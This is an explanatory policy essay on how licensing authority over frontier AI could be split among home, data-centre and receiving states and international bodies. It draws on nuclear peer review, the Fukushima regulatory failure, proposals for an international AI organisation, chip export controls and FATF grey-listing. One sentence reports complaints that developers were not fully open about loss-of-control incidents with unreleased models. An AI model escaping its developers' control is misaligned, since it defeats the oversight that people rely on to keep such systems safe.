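# Dividing licensing authority over frontier AI between national regulators and an international body

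## What a licence is and which powers can be divided

A frontier AI licence is official permission that a developer legally needs to train or release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Governments already license airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks, and since 2023 researchers and some legislators have proposed licensing AI too. Most of those proposals concern a single country. But a company can have its headquarters in one country, train its model on computers in a second and sell access in a hundred more, and an accident could cause harm across borders. Someone therefore has to decide which government grants the licence, whether anyone else may refuse it, and who checks the regulator. An international body (any treaty organisation or group of states with a role in licensing) could do all of this work, a small part of it, or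 none.

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) made an early and detailed case for AI licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. In the industries they took as models, a company first gets permission, then reports regularly to the government and follows safety rules. They thought this was justified only for the riskiest AI, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and milder regulation looks inadequate. They also worried that licensing could burden newcomers and strengthen dominant firms.

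OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. But the US state laws passed by June 2026 require much less. A developer must write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, and assess and reduce the risks of its models. Licensing has since returned to Congress, where there were three serious AI bills in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out one of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

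### Permission, testing and notice

If the regulator does nothing, a developer that needs a licence must wait, while one that only has a duty to notify can inform the regulator and carry on. This difference is a quick way to tell a licence from similar requirements. The EU's rules for the largest models begin with a duty to notify.

In the United States, even notice is formally voluntary. Under the Federal Register text of *Executive Order 14409* (2026), developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Section 3(c) adds that nothing there authorises a mandatory licence. However, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice because the government has intervened in particular releases.

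Compulsory testing falls in between. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers to give a Department of Energy programme their data, weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and architecture before deployment. According to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the programme would analyse the material and use its findings in recommendations for Congress. A developer that refused to submit its model could not deploy it, but this is a weaker power than letting a regulator block deployment because of the test results.

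An emergency power also lets a government block a model, but the government has to notice the danger and act first. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the US Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains.

These defaults matter most when a regulator is short of staff. Developers must wait if a licensing office falls behind, but under a notification system they can proceed unchecked. A mandatory test can also let developers through if the testing body lacks capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposed test would bind only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Legislators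 can also reverse a licence's default by adding silent approval, a rule that an application counts as approved if the regulator does not answer in time.

### Licensing the training run or the release

A release licence resembles the approval of a new drug. The model already exists, so examiners can test it, and the developer must show that it meets the standard before selling it. A training licence comes earlier and covers the training run, the computation that produces the model or trains it further. A run's size is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

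Anderljung and colleagues doubted that a release licence would be enough, for several reasons. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and staff can leak it. Developers use new models internally and show them to outside testers long before launch, so the line between development and deployment is blurry. A company might also never release a model, and instead use it to produce inventions to sell. These were mostly predictions in 2023, but by September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group writing to the US Senate with many others, was complaining that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. A release licence comes too late to address such incidents.

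Whoever licenses a training run has no finished model to examine. They may have a smaller model built in a similar way, and might be able to extrapolate from it. Anderljung and colleagues raised the possibility that researchers could find scaling laws that predict dangerous capabilities from a model's data, algorithm and computing power. The conditions they proposed for a training licence therefore mostly concern the developer: security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run. They also proposed testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save partway through training. Under a licence that required these tests, the developer would need permission to start the run and repeated permission to continue it.

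A regulator can require separate approval at more than one stage. Nuclear regulators issue one permit to build a reactor and another licence to operate it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) borrows from that practice and considers requiring approval at three points: training, publication of the weights, and access through an API, where customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. A developer can switch off an API the day a regulator withdraws permission, but nobody can recall published weights once others have copied them, so a decision to allow their release is in effect final. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the US House, would add another point by having government evaluators test models before the developer deploys them internally.

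A regulator can also license the company itself, the way bank regulators license banks, and leave individual training runs to the company's judgement as long as the company stays in good standing.

### Seven powers

It is better to treat licensing authority as seven powers than as one that a state either keeps or gives up, because different bodies can hold them.

Someone has to write the standard that sets which tests a developer runs and which results are too dangerous to accept. Companies still do much of this themselves, and the September letter asked senators to give the job to government. One level of government can fairly easily use standards written at another. Members of the World Trade Organization have already committed to using international standards in domestic regulation as far as possible. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety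 Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for US states. Minimum standards in a treaty would work the same way. Every national licence would have to meet them, and any country could require more.

Examining the application is the technical work of running tests and reading the developer's evidence. The bills in Congress disagree about who should do it. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations. With only about five frontier developers to cover, the Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. Moving examination to an international body raises the harder problem of secrecy. An examiner who holds the weights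 holds the company's most valuable asset, and states would have to trust foreign inspectors not to pass it to their own governments.

Deciding is separate from examining, though one office often does both. A minister can read a damning test report and still approve the model. Executive Order 14409 comes close to providing for examination without a decision. The National Security Agency sets the threshold for a "covered" model using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, but no agency gains a right to refuse. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls that benchmark the scaffolding of a workable mandatory regime. That may be right, but a government could keep the benchmark for years without ever creating such a regime.

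Monitoring begins once the licence is granted and includes usage reports, audits of data centres, incident reports and site visits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is one of the few proposals that divide this work between national and international bodies. Under it, each state pre-approves frontier training runs and audits the data centres on its territory, while an International AI Agency harmonises and monitors the national regimes. The agency watches regulators more than companies. Checking whether a national regulator does its job requires different access, and probably far less of it, than checking whether a model is safe.

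Suspending or revoking a licence depends on speed and physical control. An international body can order a developer to stop, but someone with authority over the building has to enforce the order. The law can also cause delays. Mark and Scher advise US regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and from when, because a company that already holds a right to proceed can demand fair procedure before losing it. Refusing a licence at the outset is therefore likely to be easier than withdrawing it later.

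The power to punish covers fines, bans on directors, exclusion from a market and, in finance, prison. National governments can enforce these penalties through their courts and police. A treaty body would have to rely on those courts and police, or withhold something it controls itself, such as a certificate that other states require.

The last power, making someone pay for harm, gets the least attention. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed also relies on liability to enforce its other duties, but it states the principle in a single line and leaves a workable standard for later. The gaps are wider across borders. If a model approved in one country injures people in another, the victims need a court that will hear their case, and it is also unclear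 whether the approving state owes them anything if its regulator was careless.

States can share or transfer any of the seven powers without the others. They could write a common standard but each decide alone whether to grant a licence. They could also keep that decision and let foreign examiners repeat the tests, or give an international body only the power to suspend a licence.

### Home, data-centre and receiving states

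National authority can also be divided between states. The home state, where the developer is based and whose regulator licenses it first, has power over the company's managers, assets and permission to operate. If the training run takes place in another country, that data-centre state has power over the machines and their electricity. It can stop a run that the home state supports, but it may know little about the developer and has an investment to protect.

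A receiving state is one whose people use the model or bear its risks while another state licenses the developer. Its main source of influence is its power to deny the developer access to its market, but this threat is weak if the country wants the product. Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, told the BBC in December 2026 that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Closing the market also doesn't protect the country from a stolen model, or from an attacker abroad who uses a legal one.

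Receiving states can try to examine models themselves, but they depend on the home state for that too. Before Executive Order 14409 shortened the review window to 30 days, industry reportedly worried that a longer window could stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests (The Washington Times, 2026). Conner lists sharing models with foreign governments among the issues the unpublished US framework leaves open.

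### The two fears

One fear is that a home state will rubber-stamp a licence application from its national champion, a company whose success the government treats as a national interest. In the opening section of Executive Order 14409, for example, the US government promises to enhance American "global AI dominance" and not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. Officials who answer to that government know it would prefer them to grant the licence. A regulator can also examine an application properly, grant the licence, and then practise forbearance, choosing not to act on a problem it knows of or could find. It can fail without any bad intent, too. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a regulator with too little expertise comes to depend on what companies tell it, which makes capture more likely.

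A home state that has a motive to review a model leniently will not necessarily do so. Its citizens are usually exposed to the model too, and a government that expects to be blamed for a disaster has some reason to examine it carefully.

The opposite fear is that an international body will block a state's development for political reasons, or that the state's rivals will capture the body. The closest published argument concerns national governments. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if the White House vets models before release, it stands between a developer and its revenue and can extract concessions that have little to do with safety. The institute points to China, where the government holds a veto over which AI products its citizens can use. The same argument applies to an international veto. Members of an international body could trade a vote on a model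 for a vote on tariffs, or delay a competitor by asking for another round of tests. In one respect an international veto is worse, since a company can lobby its own government and try to turn voters against it, but has little influence over a foreign delegation.

A regulator can err by approving a dangerous training run or by refusing a safe one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a home regulator approves 60% of dangerous runs and refuses 5% of safe ones, while an international regulator approves 20% of dangerous runs and refuses 20% of safe ones. If a run needs both approvals and the two regulators err independently, only 12% of dangerous runs are approved (0.6 × 0.2), but 24% of safe ones are refused (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), almost five times as many as under the home regulator alone. Independence is an optimistic assumption. If both regulators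 rely on the same tests from the same developer, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and the second approval will catch fewer of them.

### One training run, three states

A single case makes it easier to compare ways of dividing the powers. A developer based in State A wants to train a model using 10^27 FLOP in a data centre in State B, for users in State C. That is ten times the threshold for a frontier model in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If the data centre sustains 10^20 operations a second, the run takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, which leaves time to test checkpoints and reconsider whether the run should continue.

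The developer has tested smaller models built by the same method, but competent examiners could disagree about what the results show. A's government wants the training run to go ahead. B has the computers and earns money from them. C has neither the company nor the computers, but its people will use the model and bear part of the risk.

The case is hard because the test results are ambiguous. If they had been plainly bad, an approval would have discredited A's regulator. As it is, an honest regulator and an obedient one could both approve the model and give the same reasons. An international body could likewise refuse out of caution or malice and justify either refusal equally well. Outsiders who see only the decision cannot tell what motivated it. They would need to see how the regulator reached it, or have a right to test the model themselves.

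The seven designs below handle the case differently. They are ordered from most national to most international, but only roughly, because a design can centralise one power and leave the other six with national regulators.

1. National licensing with peer review, as in nuclear safety: each state licenses its own developers, and other states question it about how it does so.
2. National licensing in certified states: an international body checks whether a state's licensing system is adequate, and the state then decides each application.
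3. Mutual recognition, as in aviation: each state accepts the licences that the others grant.
4. Sponsorship, as in seabed mining: a state vouches for a company before an international body and must supervise it.
5. International override: the state acts first, and the international body steps in if the state fails.
6. Dual-key approval: the run may start only if the national and the international regulator both approve.
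7. Central licensing of the largest developers, as in euro-area banking: companies above a significance threshold, a test of size or risk, answer to a central regulator, which may also hold a take-over power to claim other cases from national offices.

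## National licensing with peer review: the nuclear model

Each country decides alone whether a reactor on its territory may run, even though an accident can spread fallout over several countries. Other states can read the country's reports, question it and, if invited, send experts to review its regulator. An AI version of this design would leave all seven licensing powers with national governments.

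### The case for leaving the licence with the state

A national regulator answers to people who can act on its mistakes. In the United States, opponents of a reactor licence can challenge it in federal court, the Senate votes on the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and congressional committees oversee the agency's work, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

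National regulators also know more about what they license. The NRC keeps at least two inspectors permanently at every operating plant, while an international team stays for a week or two. An AI regulator in the developer's own country could have staff inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. This arrangement also keeps secrets safer, because foreign reviewers who study a regulator's procedures don't need to hold a model's weights.

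States have also accepted this arrangement. The Convention on Nuclear Safety had 98 parties in April 2026, including the United States, China and Russia. A modest treaty that the countries with reactors have joined may well do more good than a strict one they would refuse. But membership requires little of a government, so the number of parties is weak evidence that the treaty changes what regulators do.

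### What the treaty requires

Governments adopted the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* in 1994 at a conference called by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental organisation for nuclear energy. Article 7 requires each state to have a licensing system, forbid anyone to run a reactor without a licence, inspect plants, and be able to suspend, modify or revoke a licence. Article 9 gives the licence holder prime responsibility for safety, so an operator can't use the regulator's approval as an excuse.

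Article 8 is meant to stop regulators from rubber-stamping applications. The regulator must have adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and the state must ensure an "effective separation" between it and any body that promotes nuclear energy. The treaty does not define "effective", an omission that later mattered in Japan.

Articles 5 and 20 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety provide for international peer review. Each state reports on how it meets its obligations, the others read the report and send questions, and all of them discuss the reports at review meetings no more than three years apart. Neither the meeting nor the IAEA can refuse or revoke a licence. If two states disagree about what the treaty requires, Article 29 obliges them only to consult each other at a meeting.

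The preamble calls this an "incentive Convention". The idea is that regulators will do better work if they have to explain it to competent colleagues from abroad. That depends a good deal on embarrassment, which other articles limit. The debates are confidential (Article 27), and the parties must adopt the public summary by consensus (Article 25), so a state can block a sentence it dislikes. Progress is also hard to measure. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed the parties for a 2010 report, half of those that responded said the lack of performance metrics limited the convention's usefulness.

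Neighbouring states get slightly more under Article 17, which requires a state planning a reactor to consult nearby parties that the reactor is likely to affect and, if they ask, to give them enough information to make their own safety assessment. This is the closest thing in the treaty to a right for receiving states. The article would need rewriting for AI, because the people a model puts at risk may live far from the data centre.

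### How a peer review mission works

Governments' reports about themselves are a weak check, so the IAEA also offers the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), in which foreign regulators visit and review a national regulator. The convention does not require these visits. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes an early mission in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

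1. **Invitation.** The host government asks for a mission and settles its scope. Japan asked for a review of nuclear power plant safety, leaving out radiation protection.
2. **Self-assessment.** The regulator answers a questionnaire based on IAEA safety standards and sends its laws, guides and internal documents. In Japan's case five experts then came for four days in February 2007 to check the answers and agree on the issues for the main visit.
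3. **Team.** The IAEA assembles senior regulators from other countries. Ten came to Tokyo from nine states, all with reactors of their own, under the head of the French regulator.
4. **Visit.** For six days in June the team interviewed officials, read documents and watched an inspection at a power plant.
5. **Findings.** The team lists recommendations, suggestions and good practices, and ties them to passages in the IAEA standards. It handed over draft notes on the last day, and the final report followed in December.
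6. **Follow-up.** Some years later the host can invite a second team to check what it has done.

The 2010 mission to the United States produced 2 recommendations and 20 suggestions, and the 2014 follow-up closed one of the recommendations and 19 of the suggestions. This good record suggests that a willing regulator takes the advice seriously. But the host chooses when the reviewers come and what they look at, and the US mission covered only operating reactors. The IAEA describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit". It also sensibly warns readers not to compare the number of recommendations between countries, but this makes it harder for outsiders to tell a weak regulator from a strong one.

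(Proposals for an "IAEA for AI", which Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, examines, mostly have the agency's separate weapons inspections in mind.)

### Japan before and after Fukushima

In 2007 Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was attached to the energy agency inside the economy ministry. The energy agency and the ministry both promoted nuclear power, and the economy minister signed the licences. On paper this looks like the arrangement that Article 8 was written to prevent.

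The 2007 team nevertheless found NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency. Its report notes that the law required the minister to put safety first if safety and promotion conflicted. The team only suggested that future legislation could reflect NISA's independence more clearly. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) claimed that the IAEA had given Japan the same advice on independence in 2007 as it did after the accident, but the 2007 wording is much milder.

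The team did recommend that Japan clarify how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, which double-checked NISA's licence reviews, because it was still unclear which body was responsible for what.

The report already contained much of what later looked damning. Utilities had covered up past events, and whistleblowers had exposed falsified data at TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Events at foreign plants had usually not led to countermeasures in Japan, partly because NISA did not systematically inspect and enforce utilities' responses to them. Japan also had no legal rules for accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand, because the authorities considered preventive measures sufficient. Utilities prepared for such accidents voluntarily. The team responded by suggesting that NISA "continue to develop" a systematic approach to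 such accidents.

Japan did not invite a follow-up team before the accident. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the next full mission, said the 2007 team had also raised problems with inspections and that Japan never acted on them, according to Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016).

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at Fukushima Daiichi and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which held 900 hours of hearings. It concluded in 2012 that the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had amounted to "regulatory capture", as Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports.

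Experienced regulators called NISA independent in 2007, probably in part because they were assessing whether it had the power to say no rather than whether it ever did. A visiting team can establish that power from laws and organisation charts. To find out whether the regulator uses it, the team would have to pick old decisions and trace why the regulator accepted what the company offered. The 2007 reviewers had six days and relied heavily on evidence from the organisations under review. A better report would not necessarily have prevented the meltdowns, since Japan could have ignored that one too.

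In 2012, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the economy ministry. A new mission came in January 2016, and IAEA (2016) reported that the regulator had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence. The mission's leader, Philippe Jamet, called the inspection rules "very complex and very rigid" and said that inspectors should be free to go where they want at any plant, at any time. This time Japan acted, changing its inspection law the following year. A follow-up team came in 2020, and another mission came in January and February 2026. The Nuclear Regulation Authority published that mission's report in *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026).

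The IAEA's peer review did little in Japan in 2007, when the government was satisfied with its regulator. The IAEA had no more power over Japan in 2016, but by then the country had suffered a disaster and wanted a regulator people could trust. Peer review seems to help governments that already want to improve, and it gives reformers inside a regulator findings they can cite.

### After the accident: the amendment that failed

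Switzerland tried to strengthen the convention by proposing an amendment to Article 18, on design and construction. It would have required states to aim to avoid long-term contamination outside the plant, for both existing and new reactors. According to the NRC's report, the parties considered the proposal thoroughly and agreed not to amend the treaty. In February 2015 they unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead, which restates the aim of preventing accidents and limiting their consequences but creates no new requirements.

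The declaration has had some effect on what governments must explain. Its second principle concerns regular safety assessments. Most countries comprehensively review each plant at set intervals, but the United States does not, so it has to argue at some length in its national report that continuous inspections achieve the same thing. The 2010 peer review team agreed. A state can therefore keep an unusual practice, but it has to defend it in writing to experts.

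The parties reaffirmed the declaration at their latest review meeting, in Vienna in April 2026. Before the meeting they exchanged 5,481 written questions, of which only 79 went unanswered (Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, *Summary Report*, 2026). France sent questions or comments to more than 80 countries and received more than 240 questions (ASNR, the French regulator, *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 2026). This is far more scrutiny than any government now faces over AI.

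But participation was uneven. Eleven of the 98 parties did not attend, 13 submitted no report and 33 asked no written questions. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, and neither do most of the 33. The states that took little part were therefore mainly those exposed to risks from other countries' plants without having any of their own. They may see little to gain, or lack the experts to read a foreign safety report. Receiving states could easily end up in the same position with AI, since even fewer countries have a frontier developer from which their regulators could gain experience.

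Parties at the meeting also disputed who counts as the responsible state. Russia tried to report on the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which its forces occupy. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected this, insisting that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant. The summary report addresses the dispute only in a footnote, which records that some parties disagreed.

### Has peer review restrained the United States?

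Since 2025, the United States has been changing how it regulates reactors, which makes it a good test of whether peer review can restrain a powerful state. Executive Order 14215, of February 2025, ended the exemption that had let independent agencies such as the NRC issue rules without White House review. It also required their chairmen to coordinate policies and priorities with the president's office. In May, another order required reform of the NRC.

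People disagree about how bad this is. *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator* warns that less independence and schedule-driven reviews are likely to lead to corner-cutting. They could also hurt American reactor vendors, since foreign buyers treat a US licence as a mark of quality. Stein replies in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never wholly independent and that this is not necessarily a problem. Either way, the changes bear directly on Article 8, and foreign regulators had good reason to ask about them.

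The review process did put the first order on the record. The US report, which the NRC finished in August 2025, describes the order in its section on independence and says the agency was still evaluating it. Elsewhere, the report says the NRC has "a critical role in supporting America's nuclear energy future", which is odd because the treaty separates regulation from promotion.

The summary of the April 2026 meeting says that stable funding helps protect regulators' independence, but it does not mention the American changes. Delegates may have pressed the United States hard in private, but there is no public sign that this slowed or altered anything. The United States last hosted a full IRRS mission in 2010. In 2023 a group of fellow parties also told it to decide when it would host another, and more than two years later the NRC was "currently evaluating" the idea.

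### The training run under this design

Suppose that States A and B have signed an AI treaty copied from the nuclear convention, and that a developer in A uses machines in B. The nuclear convention gives responsibility to the state with jurisdiction over the installation, and a reactor's operator is normally in that same state. The AI treaty would have to specify whether the developer needs a licence from A, from B or from both.

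If A is the licensing state, its regulator examines the ambiguous test results and approves the run. B can still refuse to host it, and C can send questions. In the latest nuclear review cycle, national reports were due on 1 September, questions on 15 December and answers on 16 March. A 116-day training run that began on the day the reports were due would finish on 26 December, eleven weeks before A had to answer C. Even then, the answer would probably concern A's licensing system in general, since that is what the reports describe.

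A could invite a review mission, which might teach an honest but inexperienced regulator a lot. The mission would find it harder to detect an obedient regulator, which could present a sound law, a separate office and a well-organised file, much as NISA did. To do better, reviewers would need to come uninvited soon after a decision, choose which files to open, and have enough technical skill to judge whether the test results supported the licence. Even then A could keep the licence in force, but C would at least learn whether A's regulator had examined the model before approving it.

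## National licensing in internationally certified states

Under certification, a state whose licensing system fails an international audit loses trade with the states that pass. This gives governments a stronger reason to act on criticism than peer review, which leaves them free to ignore it.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues set out a detailed proposal for an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, not companies or models. It would cover only civilian AI, because they expected military agreements to take much longer.

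### What the organisation would check

The IAIO would write minimum standards together with national regulators, drawing on expertise from companies and academics. The standards sketched in the proposal would require three kinds of national licence: one for each model trained with more than a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, one for companies that train large models, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer, and it would have to report customers who were training frontier models, which would give the regulator a source of information besides the developer.

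Auditors would ask whether a state has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them. The 2007 reviewers in Japan mostly established that the regulator had the power to refuse applications, so Trager and colleagues are right to suggest that auditors also judge what a system achieves. But this is hard when a regulator makes few decisions. If one application in ten deserves refusal, a regulator that received ten would still have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing no bad ones. Ten approvals in a row therefore wouldn't prove that it was approving applications without proper scrutiny, and auditors would have to review the files to find out.

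A certified state could trade freely in AI and advanced chips. A small state that couldn't afford its own inspectors could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but its own authorities would impose any penalties. States with leading developers would do their own monitoring, which would keep most trade secrets within their borders.

Some secrets would still matter, because whoever writes the standards needs to know what the newest methods can do. The paper suggests that a state could recommend a standard without revealing the technical reasons for it, but accepts that this would be less persuasive. Rival states might well suspect that the standard favored the proposing state's own companies.

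One proposal is for the international body to reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for states advanced in nuclear technology. Those states might not join otherwise. However, they are also the hardest to discipline, and they would help run the body that is supposed to discipline them.

### Making the punishment automatic

The IAIO could withdraw a state's certificate, but its members would have to punish that state through their own laws. They would refuse to import AI products or goods made with AI if any of the AI came from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to sell specialised chips to that state.

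International punishments often fail because each country wants the others to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues propose making the trade bans a condition of certification, which they say partly reverses this incentive. Once the bans are in domestic law, they stay in force by default, and a government that wants to spare the offender has to change its law and put its own certificate at risk.

Some invented figures show when this works. Suppose State X fails its audit, and State Y does $10 billion of AI trade a year with X and $100 billion with the other certified states. Under an ordinary agreement, Y would lose $10 billion by punishing X and get little in return. Under the stricter rule, Y would risk $100 billion by refusing to punish X. If the figures were swapped, Y would do better to leave the scheme and keep trading with X, and other states might make the same calculation. The paper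 acknowledges that the exit of a key state could start a cascade that weakened the agreement or ended it.

The rule also doesn't end the political dispute, because governments that would have argued about whether to punish a state would argue about whether to decertify it instead. A ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified model helped design it, and a government that disliked the ban could inspect goods less carefully.

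Trade law is probably a smaller obstacle. Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization agreements allow restrictions that protect safety or essential security, as long as the restrictions are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A common standard and a published audit would help a government show that its restrictions qualify.

### A narrower sanction: withholding chips

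In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in 2024 and posted in 2025, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield relies on chip export restrictions alone to back up international oversight. He proposes that countries introduce national pre-approval in stages, after a duty to give notice and then a duty to assess risks. An International AI Agency would oversee these national systems, and a separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to states that don't accept IAEA safeguards.

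Of the two proposed international bodies, the IAIO would mostly examine governments, while Belfield's agency would also monitor companies and data centres and might eventually inspect them. Belfield describes the difference as a spectrum, since the IAIO could also monitor companies if their governments asked.

Chips are much easier to control than products that contain AI. They are physical objects, and their supply chain runs through a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement among those five governments could work. Chips also go out of date quickly, so stockpiling is a poor defence against controls. These would mainly target what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a state that attracts developers by leaving them unregulated.

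An export ban doesn't affect chips that a country already owns. Belfield discusses a technical remedy in which each chip would need a regularly renewed digital certificate and would slow down or stop without it. The sanction would then take effect quickly, but a buyer would have to accept that foreigners could switch off its data centres.

### What grey-listing does to a country

The closest working example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created to set standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It publicly names states whose systems are inadequate, though it does not certify states. Trager and colleagues used it as one of their models.

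The process starts with a mutual evaluation, in which assessors visit a country and rate how well its laws and institutions match 40 recommendations and how well the system works in practice on 11 outcomes. FATF's members then adopt the report at a plenary meeting. A country with serious deficiencies enters a further review and has a year to correct them, according to U4, a research service run with Transparency International. FATF gives priority to countries with larger financial sectors, such as those with more than $5 billion in assets.

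If the country doesn't fix the problems in time, FATF names it publicly. Countries on the grey list have agreed to an action plan with deadlines, as FATF's *grey list* (2026) explains. The blacklist is for countries that don't cooperate. In October 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF called for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

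Grey-listing carries no official sanctions, but it can still be costly for a country through what economists call market enforcement. Banks abroad treat the list as a warning about regulatory risk, and some cut ties with the country to save on compliance costs.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, whereas early studies often found little or no economic damage. They used quarterly data from 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, and a statistical method that selects which other influences on capital flows to control for. They also found that money tended to leave a country a few quarters before its listing was announced, which suggests that local investors expected it.

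In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) tried to isolate what the formal listing adds after banks have reacted to the evaluation, partly by comparing flows just before and just after the publication date. They estimate that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, which is smaller but still substantial. Only 40 to 70% of the loss was recovered after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A country may therefore continue to receive lower inflows after its government has fixed its system.

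It is much less clear whether the listed countries become better at stopping money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. Lagarda and Verastegui cite the argument that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. An AI regulator under the same pressure could hire staff and publish procedures without ever refusing a licence.

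An AI scheme might also get less support from market pressure. Banks react to the grey list because their own regulators can punish them for dealing with criminals. A company that buys access to a model from an uncertified state faces no such penalty unless its own government imposes one.

### Are powerful states spared?

Critics often complain that FATF lists weak states and spares powerful ones. FATF published its latest evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026, after a visit in March. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) quotes the main findings. The United States did well on nine of the 11 outcomes but received the lowest rating for supervising professions such as lawyers and estate agents, and for the transparency of company ownership. The ownership rating was the same as in 2016.

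In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to tell the government who owns them. The Treasury suspended most of that requirement in March 2025 and permanently exempted domestic companies in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). About 11,667 foreign companies a year would still have to report, compared with the 32 million companies the original rule was meant to cover, according to FATF's report.

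FATF put the United States in "enhanced follow-up", which means more frequent reporting and a list of reforms to complete within three years, but did not put it on the grey list. A small country with nine good results out of 11 might also have avoided the grey list, so the decision is limited evidence of favouritism. The assessors reported the problem and asked for the exemption to be removed. But a country can easily present a mixed report as a success if it isn't listed. The Treasury announced that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system, while the trade press ran headlines such as Appel's *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (2026).

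Wealth alone doesn't keep a country off FATF's grey list. FATF added Kuwait in February (FATF 2026), and Monaco was on the list until October. Neither could do much damage to the countries that listed it. Russia is a harder case because FATF suspended its membership in February 2023 but has not blacklisted it.

Listing a powerful state might also have less effect. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. A foreign bank can drop its partners in a small country but would struggle to do without dollar payments.

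### When the offender makes the chips or the models

AI would make this problem worse, because few countries supply the technology. If the IAIO decertified the United States, members would have to give up American models. The UK business secretary already fears losing access to the newest ones, so his government seems unlikely to ban them all.

Other countries could in theory stop the United States from getting chips, since manufacturing depends on Taiwan and on equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. Belfield considers a related threat, in which allies withhold their resources from an American AI project that excludes them. He doubts it would be very credible because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence.

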